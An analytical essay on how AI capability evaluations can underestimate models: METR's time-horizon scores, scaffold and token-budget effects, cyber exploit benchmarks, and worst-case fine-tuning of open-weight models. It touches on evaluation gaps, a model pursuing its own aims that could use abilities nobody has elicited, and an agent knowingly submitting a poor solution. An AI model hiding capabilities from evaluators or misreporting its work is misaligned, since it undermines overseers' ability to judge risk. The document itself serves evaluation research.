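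The limited access mattered because OpenAI later made large gains by giving well-tuned models reasoning training, which METR could not have attempted through that interface. METR's result is therefore some guide to what an outsider can do with prompts and tools, but a poor guide to what the developer, or a well-funded thief with the weights, can do with more training.

### A score in hours

METR designed its protocol for risks from AI systems that can carry out harmful tasks without help. A small team was meant to complete it in about a month. The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person, and level n covers tasks of 4ⁿ to 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get L. They then convert L into a score in hours:

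**H = 4^L ÷ 60.**

One of METR's example profiles shows how this works:

| Level | Human time | Example task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research question | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a Linux server | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Build a phishing site with a plausible domain | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 0.1 |
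| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 |

The success rates add up to L = 3.34, so H is 4^3.34 ÷ 60, or about 1.7 hours. Failures on the shorter tasks offset successes on the longer ones. METR wanted an evenly spaced scale that a developer could use to state a safety buffer and that would keep its meaning when testers added new tasks.

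The developer raises H to allow for further training, elicitation and outside fine-tuning before comparing it with a threshold. METR cited its GPT-4 experiment for rough estimates of the elicitation gap.

Suppose better elicitation adds 8 points at levels 1 to 4 of the example, with success rates capped at 1. L rises to 3.64 and H to about 2.6 hours. With 16 points, H would be about 3.6 hours, roughly double the original score. These figures are only illustrations, because the GPT-4 experiment used other tasks and a gain in points may not carry over. But they show that a difference the experiment could not detect would matter a good deal in a safety decision.

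### The bound and what became of it

METR did not think it could yet defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one "very conservative" bound. It judged that a model with an H below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, whether the developer stored it, used it internally, released it or scaled it up as much as fourfold. An H of one hour corresponds to an L of about 2.95. A model that could do every task in levels 0 to 2 and nothing longer would have an H of 64 minutes, just over the limit.

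METR did not say what score would make a model dangerous, so its one-hour bound has no stated safety margin. The worm in level 6 can serve as a rough example of a dangerous task. It takes a person at least 64 hours, so a one-hour bound would leave a 64-fold margin in task length, or six doublings. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, that margin would last two years.

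Judging by METR's later measure, the 50% time horizon, models passed one hour in 2025. METR added GPT-5 to its results that August, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The bound did not cover models above an hour, so these results did not contradict it, but METR had to assess the most capable models another way.

In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The whole range is above an hour, yet METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. It based this judgment on an aggressive extrapolation of time horizons over the next six months, the model's reasoning traces, and OpenAI's assertions about the model's training, elicitation and expected abilities. METR warned that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend.

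That warning was reasonable. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 7.6 hours in six months. Three months after the warning, METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from a different developer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate at about 12 hours. The interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result does not prove that the trend had broken, but a safety case would have to allow for the possibility that it had.

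### How the 50% horizon differs from the 2024 score

METR now fits a logistic curve to a model's results, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In the current procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task six times. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times skilled contractors took in successful attempts.

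The old and new measures give similar results when success declines evenly with task length. In the example profile, the success rate is 0.5 at level 3, where a typical task takes two hours, and H is 1.7 hours. The two measures can differ sharply when a test doesn't have enough difficult tasks. If a suite stopped at level 4, H could never exceed 4⁵ ÷ 60, or about 17 hours, and a model that reached that limit would clearly be too capable for the test. A fitted curve has no such limit and may cross 50% far beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends on a few failures.

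A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average therefore offers little protection against an attacker who needs one of the tasks that the model always completes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes is always much shorter. A developer who sets a threshold in hours therefore has to state the success rate as well.

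### Running out of long tasks

In 2024 METR wrote in *Resources*, a guide to its evaluation materials, that its task suite was "fairly unlikely" to saturate prematurely. It also acknowledged that the suite had few tasks at the hard end, with only one or two at the top two levels. Two years later the shortage of long tasks had become the main limit on METR's measurements.

METR published a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR (2026) wrote that even then it contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By the end of winter the suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

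| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min – 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, suite 1.1 | 4.9 h | 2.7 – 10.4 h | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, suite 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 – 66 h | 12 |

METR (2026) gives the original estimate for Opus 4.5 in a note on the measure's limitations, and the revised estimate comes from Metavert's reading of METR's data. The revision barely changed the estimate but made it much more precise, although METR had also corrected an error in its analysis by then. Less than three months after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic released a model that the new suite measured about as imprecisely as the old suite had measured Opus 4.5.

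This undermines one of the protocol's safeguards, under which a developer who wanted to be 95% confident that a model was below a threshold could repeat the tests until the whole interval was below it. Repeating the tests averages out luck within each task, but it does not add long tasks. If the threshold were 20 hours, Opus 4.6's central estimate would be below it, but the top of its interval would be more than three times the threshold. The developer would have to build new tasks or treat the model as over the threshold.

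METR built some of those tasks for its next update, in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the best models have used up most of the 64-fold margin in the worm example.

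One weakness of the new numbers is that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people have spent a week or more on a test task. Models also remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

Horizons on test tasks may also overstate what models can do in everyday work. Faisal cites Ramez Naam, an author and investor, who used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate horizons on real work at an 80% success rate. Naam's estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. A threshold based on METR's tasks could be too strict for AI that has to do a researcher's whole job. It may be about right for hacking, where an attacker can usually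 check whether an attempt has worked, as METR's scoring software does.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong user, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time of the horizons moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A buffer in months depends mainly on the doubling time, so it is safer than a fixed threshold in hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's contractors had been more skilled on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

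Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. METR had hoped for an evenly spaced scale, but the scale was uneven just below its one-hour bound. A model with a horizon of 3 minutes would have seemed to have a 20-fold margin below that bound, but the first tenfold of the margin gave little protection.

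### Whether better scaffolds still matter

METR runs most of its time horizon tests with two general scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model act, look at the result and act again. Triframe prompts for advice before each action, generates several possible actions, has the model rate them and carries out the best. Developers have put much more engineering work into commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and optimise them for their own models. If models performed far better with these agents than with METR's scaffolds, METR's published horizons would be too low.

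*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from 2026, makes this argument. It attributes much of the recent change in real-world abilities to Claude Code and Codex and calls METR's setup "almost certainly worse". It also says that METR does not test models inside either product, which is mistaken. METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as early as April 2025 and saw no major improvement.

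In February 2026, METR (2026) repeated the comparison with newer versions. It recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial agents did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. A person usually checks the work of these products, but nobody does so in METR's tests. The critic may therefore still be right about everyday use. An attacker who supervises an agent closely could also get better results from it than METR's tests show.

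METR's budget for Opus 4.5 was 8 million tokens per task, and quadrupling it for Claude Code barely changed the time horizon. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had specialised for Codex. That version might do better in Codex, though METR's researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. Doubling it would still equal about four months of progress at the pace of early 2026.

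The comparison does not show that the scaffold gap has shrunk since 2024, because METR compared a bare scaffold with its own best one and counted tasks solved in 2024, but compared its standard scaffolds with commercial ones and measured horizons in 2026. Neither study found a large gain from changing the scaffold around a well-trained model, at least for self-contained tasks that a computer can score. In preliminary runs, though, ReAct worked better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, so a tester who kept the scaffold that suited an older model could underestimate a newer one.

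Token budgets changed far more than the scaffolds. METR's agents had 500,000 tokens per task in 2024, while Opus 4.5 had 16 times as many and GPT-5 had 32 times as many. The 2024 protocol required a budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour, and METR saw little point in going much higher because agents generally used the extra computation poorly. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets means this is no longer a safe assumption. By raising its budgets, METR kept part of the elicitation gap from growing.

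### A 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3

The setup made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test that measures reasoning by having an AI work out unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The adapted setup added 29.7 points, and the full gain may be larger because 100% is the maximum score.

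The choice of setup also changed which model looked stronger. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. A developer who considered a new model safe because it scored below an older one could have drawn the wrong conclusion from these results. OpenAI had already reported a score of 99.9% for an earlier model in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI probably used its own setup for that score too, since the later model scored so much lower on the standard one.

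These results may differ from METR's because developers train their models heavily on software work. A model trained to use command lines and code editors can manage in almost any reasonable scaffold. In an unfamiliar environment, performance may depend much more on how the setup presents the problem and what it lets the model remember. METR similarly suggested in 2024 that there might be more room for easy improvements on dangerous tasks because OpenAI had not optimised for them. If so, a small scaffold gap on coding tasks is weak evidence of a small gap on tasks such as running a laboratory.

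### Scaling laws for elicitation

Developers already use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many experiments, to predict how a model improves with more training compute. METR suggested using the same method to measure how the horizon score grows with elicitation effort, inference budget and effective compute. A developer could then calculate the allowance for, say, six more months of outside work on a model, instead of guessing it.

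In its simplest form, the law might be

**H = k × Eᵇ,**

where E is the effort in weeks of skilled work, k is the score after one week, and b shows how quickly more effort pays off. Suppose a developer spends four weeks and measures a horizon of 10 hours, while outsiders will eventually spend eight times as much effort. If b is 0.2, they reach about 15 hours. If b is 0.5, they reach about 28. With a threshold of 20 hours, the model is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second, although the developer's own test gave the same result in both. A margin transfers to a new generation only if b has not risen too far, so b is the number to measure again.

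In AISI's cyber results, a 20-fold increase in tokens lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, which suggests an exponent b of roughly 0.65 for inference budgets. But two points cannot show whether the curve bends. Effort is also harder to measure than computation, since someone who finds the right trick may achieve more in a week than others do in months. METR acknowledged that a team that fails to improve a model much in a month may have been unlucky.

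The experiments would also take time. One time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. Testing three generations of models at four levels of effort would require 12 evaluations, or 12 to 24 weeks if METR ran them one after another, not counting the elicitation work. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 3.6 months, it could grow between about 1.7-fold and threefold in that time.

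Fithian's result makes it harder to compare generations of models. If better elicitation takes an old model from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks and a new one from 5-hour tasks to 10-hour tasks, the old model's tenfold gain appears five times as large as the new model's twofold gain. Much of that difference could come from the flat part of the scale, where a small improvement in ability covers a wide range of task lengths. A law fitted to task length in hours could then make elicitation appear to be growing less effective when it was not. Fitting the law to Fithian's estimates of how difficult the tasks are for AI would avoid this problem.

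## Cyber tests repeated with better tools and larger budgets

METR found little gain from better scaffolds in March 2024, but its tests contained almost no hacking. Three months later, two Google researchers gave a closely related model, GPT-4 Turbo, tools designed for security work, and its score on one published hacking test rose from 5% to 100%. Other evaluators have since run cyber tests on several generations of models at different budgets, so cybersecurity is a good area for checking whether a gap measured on one generation holds for the next.

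### What tools added in Project Naptime

The test came from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta released in early 2024. One part covered buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with one input that would exploit the error. It could not run the program or write out its reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

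Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, considered this set-up unrealistically difficult. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model form a hypothesis, test it and try again, as human researchers do. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts and observe the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. Software then checked whether the answer worked.

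They also reran Meta's original prompt with 1, 10 and 20 attempts, which lets readers separate the effect of the tools from that of extra attempts. The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tests, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
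| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, 19 extra attempts added 18 points, while the tools added 69 points to a single attempt. Even the 18 points overstate the benefit of extra attempts, because every success with the original prompt was partial and earned half marks, which a model could get by trying an input of roughly the right length.

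Shah and colleagues cite a twentyfold improvement, which comes from comparing Meta's published score of 5% for one attempt with Naptime's 100% for several. When both get the same number of attempts, the improvement is about 35-fold with one attempt and fivefold with twenty. Ratios are unstable when the starting score is close to zero, so the difference in percentage points is a better measure of the gap.

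The tools hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older OpenAI model. A developer that set its safety margin by testing that model would have allowed 3 points for better tools, but GPT-4 Turbo would have needed 69. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model must be fairly capable to benefit from the tools, because it has to request the right code, write a working script, run the program and report the result without making a mistake.

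However, the weaker models struggled partly because the prompt never mentioned that the task required exploiting a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 26% to as much as 72% over 20 attempts, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. The old model's small gap may therefore have been partly due to another failure of elicitation.

On a second part of the benchmark, which asked models to crash a program, the best score rose from 24% to 76%, but the tools contributed less here. The researchers had also added software that detects memory errors more consistently, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt, from 16% to 32%. Naptime raised it only to 36%. Many of the programs also contained an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. After the researchers removed it, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts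 from 32% to 55%.

Naptime exposed a large measurement error, but GPT-4 Turbo's abilities were still well short of dangerous. Glazunov and Brand note that these small test programs always contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look in a large system. They thought tools like Naptime still needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work.

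### From tools to token budgets

AISI gives models suitable tools in its cyber tests, so the budget has become the more important limit. In most of these tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI first saw models complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, in 2025. In 2023, models had completed only apprentice-level tasks.

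Until late 2025, longer attempts rarely helped, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that this changed with models from November 2025, which could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

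The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. McFadyen and colleagues examined this pattern in ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, using AISI's data on 71 flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, a budget most testers would consider generous, so none of the scores was a model's maximum.

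As on most of the other benchmarks, newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. They also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. This narrows the gap at a small budget and helps explain how Claude Mythos Preview could finish even AISI's longest flag tasks within 2.5 million tokens. But newer models can also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens.

The gap therefore reappears on longer tests. AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI combined its data with METR's and found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose with the time the task takes a person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long one took millions, and a week-long one would take billions.

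The exponent of this relationship was between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that is 20 times as long needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens. If a developer replaces its one-hour tasks with 20-hour ones but keeps the old token budget, new models may appear to have reached the limit of their ability when they have only run out of tokens.

AISI ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. The models also got feedback on whether they had found the right flag, so their results would overstate their ability in areas where answers are harder to check.

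The best way to use a budget has changed too. In 2024 Glazunov and Brand hoped a model could explore several hypotheses in one long attempt, but this proved highly inefficient, so they used many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and found that newer models benefited less from splitting a fixed budget. On a set of hard mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse when the budget was split ten ways. A tester who still relies on many short attempts could therefore underestimate a 2026 model, even with the same total budget.

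### Why a steeper slope breaks the margin

If each doubling adds the same number of points, then

**success at a large budget = success at a small budget + points per doubling × number of doublings.**

AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the model would gain an average of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Suppose the capability threshold is a 20% success rate. Suppose also that an older model gained only 2 points per doubling, and its developer chose a margin of 10 points to cover the expected gain of 9.

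| Illustrative figures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2 million tokens | 5% | 5% |
| Success plus margin of 10 points | 15% | 15% |
| Points per doubling | 2 | 5.4 |
| Success at 50 million tokens | 14% | 30% |
| Capability threshold | 20% | 20% |

Both models pass the developer's check, although an attacker with 50 million tokens could take the newer one well past the threshold. The developer could widen the margin to 25 points, but it would first have to measure the new slope. It could also run the test at 25 million tokens, where the newer model would score about 25% and fail outright. The attacker's budget would then be only one doubling above the test budget, so an error in the slope would matter much less.

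Cost is not a good reason to use a small token budget for tests of this size. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Costs rise quickly for longer tasks, though, because each further doubling of the token budget adds the same few points but doubles the cost.

Each time the price of tokens halves, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy twice as many. In the example, this adds 5.4 points to the score that attacker can get from the newer model, even if the model is unchanged. A developer would miss this gain if its estimate of growth allowed only for further training.

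Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost should fall at first because more attempts have time to finish, then rise because models waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what a criminal with many possible targets would spend. An attacker who wants one particular target may spend far more, so a safety margin has to cover larger budgets too.

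### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Tools and budgets affect how capable a given model appears in tests. New models can also improve on older ones by more than the safety margin allows. In April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it through a programme called Project Glasswing only to selected organisations that maintain important software.

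*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A forecast based on the amount of security training Anthropic had planned would therefore have missed it.

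| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: exploit 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: take full control through 41 known browser-engine flaws | 0 | 21 |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The CyberGym scores are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, and those for The Last Ones are from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the other two sets of scores. In ExploitGym, both models had the same prompts and scaffold and two hours per task, so the tenfold difference reflects the models rather than a change in elicitation.

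The choice of test matters as much here as it did in 2024. A developer who ran only CyberGym would have seen a respectable improvement of 16 points. On Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag challenges, Mythos Preview scored 100%, but Opus 4.6 had already scored about 100% with 30 attempts at each challenge. *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* did not exist when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure it.

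Anthropic describes the Firefox test as 250 attempts that started from 50 groups of crashes. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, so the 181 successes are not 181 separate achievements. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

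AISI's tests support the claim of a jump on longer attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say how it would fare against well-defended ones.

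### What Epoch AI's review found

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

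The critics' view was reasonable given the evidence they had seen. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the two.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer version of the model than the one AISI first tested. The newer version completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete. With only ten attempts, luck could explain the rise from 3 to 6, but the newer version also scores well ahead on Epoch AI's index. A safety margin based on tests of an unfinished model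 has to allow for capability gains during the rest of its training.

Epoch AI could not tell how large the practical gain in finding new flaws was. Among 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were false.

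The same budget problem arises outside the laboratory. To compare Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fairly, testers would need to give both models the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws. Epoch AI does think Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and judges the severity of flaws better. That could matter in practice even if both models found the same flaws, because people would spend much less time checking the reports.

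### Whether earlier headroom would have covered it

A rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimate suggests that, if Opus 4.6 was on trend in February, Mythos Preview represented about nine months of ordinary progress in two months. Epoch AI's interval gives a range of five to fifteen months. A six-month buffer would probably have been too small, although it would have been enough at the low end of that range.

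If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's old sixfold buffer is worth about ten months. It would barely have covered nine months even if nearly all of it was left, and in the worst case, with a factor of 1.5 remaining, it would have lasted about two months. These estimates assume that hacking ability keeps pace with effective compute, which is doubtful for a model that improved this abruptly.

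Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on Google DeepMind's harder set of simulated attacks in November 2025. Epoch AI includes the same benchmark, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, in its index, and Irregular confirmed that scores from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs in April 2026, and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7% in June. Within five months, then, Gemini's zero was no longer evidence of a wide safety margin across the industry.

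*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card for Opus 4.6, notes that Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk at any safety level. It also quotes Anthropic's admission in the card that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". With no threshold and a saturated score, Anthropic could not calculate headroom. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview.

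Anthropic restricted the model because its staff had tested it on real software and seen what it could do. When capabilities jump between model generations, testing before release can replace a safety margin, because outsiders do not have the model yet. Testing offers less protection once the developer is using the model internally. Anthropic's employees began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour alignment review. Anyone who stole the model during those weeks would have had abilities that Anthropic was still discovering.

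### Can a test set an upper bound?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses Naptime to argue that no amount of testing can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Testing can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure proves little because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from information it finds while attempting the task.

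On this view, a test result is not a guarantee, even with a safety margin. The developer bases the margin on the elicitation gains found so far, and the next technique may produce a larger gain. Anyone who had tried the tools only on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have thought GPT-4 Turbo's 69 points far too large a margin.

One reply is that a developer worried about misuse only needs to know what realistic attackers could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. If evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities and still fail to find any, the attackers should fail too. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without trained refusals or permission to fine-tune it.

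AISI matches elicitation to different kinds of attacker, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computation. Meta's test and Naptime each gave a reasonable result for a different kind of attacker. Meta's 5% applies to someone who asks once and accepts the first reply, while Naptime's 100% applies to a specialist with good tools. It would be a mistake to treat the 5% as a limit on what the specialist could achieve.

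The reply is persuasive for amateurs, but even for them the bound can stop holding. Building Naptime in 2024 took experienced security researchers. By 2026, according to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and have a working exploit by morning. Amateurs now needed less skill to get the ability out of the model, as Barnett and Thiergart had thought possible. A developer that had measured how far amateurs fell short of experts with an older model would have to measure the gap again with a newer one.

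Simple scaffolds also help evaluators, because an attacker is less likely to get better results with an ingenious tool. But an evaluator may have only a few weeks and a few thousand dollars, while a government's hackers can run a model for months. Outsiders also have little reliable information about how capable those hackers are. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet the standard even for misuse, because testers probably overlook some kinds of attack.

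The reply fails for a model that pursues its own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit. For misuse, the reply depends heavily on keeping the weights secure. Being able to fine-tune a model gives evaluators an advantage only until attackers can do the same, which they can once someone leaks the weights or the developer publishes them.

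## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its open-weight models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even these versions stayed below the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers had usually relied on an assumption about how much fine-tuning could add to a model's capabilities. OpenAI measured it, though only for one model, one main training method and one date.

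### Why open weights need a permanent margin

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the released models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, also stresses that developers cannot recall such models.

The margin for published weights therefore has to cover the best fine-tuning anyone achieves for as long as the model is worth misusing, not just until the next test. Suppose a model scores 42 points, the threshold is 60, fine-tuning adds 8 points at release, and better methods add another 4 each year. The model could then reach 50 points at release, 58 after two years and 62 after three. A developer that retested it after two years would see that it was close to the threshold. The developer could add safeguards in time if it had kept the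 weights private, but it could do nothing about copies of weights it had already published.

### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated potential harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test every model both before and after adding safeguards. For open-weight models, the test without safeguards matters more because anyone can remove them.

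OpenAI's safety policy, version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains a similar rule. Testers try to approximate what the expected attacker could get from a model. They use its highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, and they fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Publishing the weights of an existing model also calls for a new assessment if the old one no longer fits. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and promises to account for the uncertainty, but it sets no numerical margin.

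Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computation, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The assumed budget was large for a model of this size. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the training cost about $4.2 million, so an allowance of 1% of training cost, like Anthropic's old one, would have been only about $42,000.

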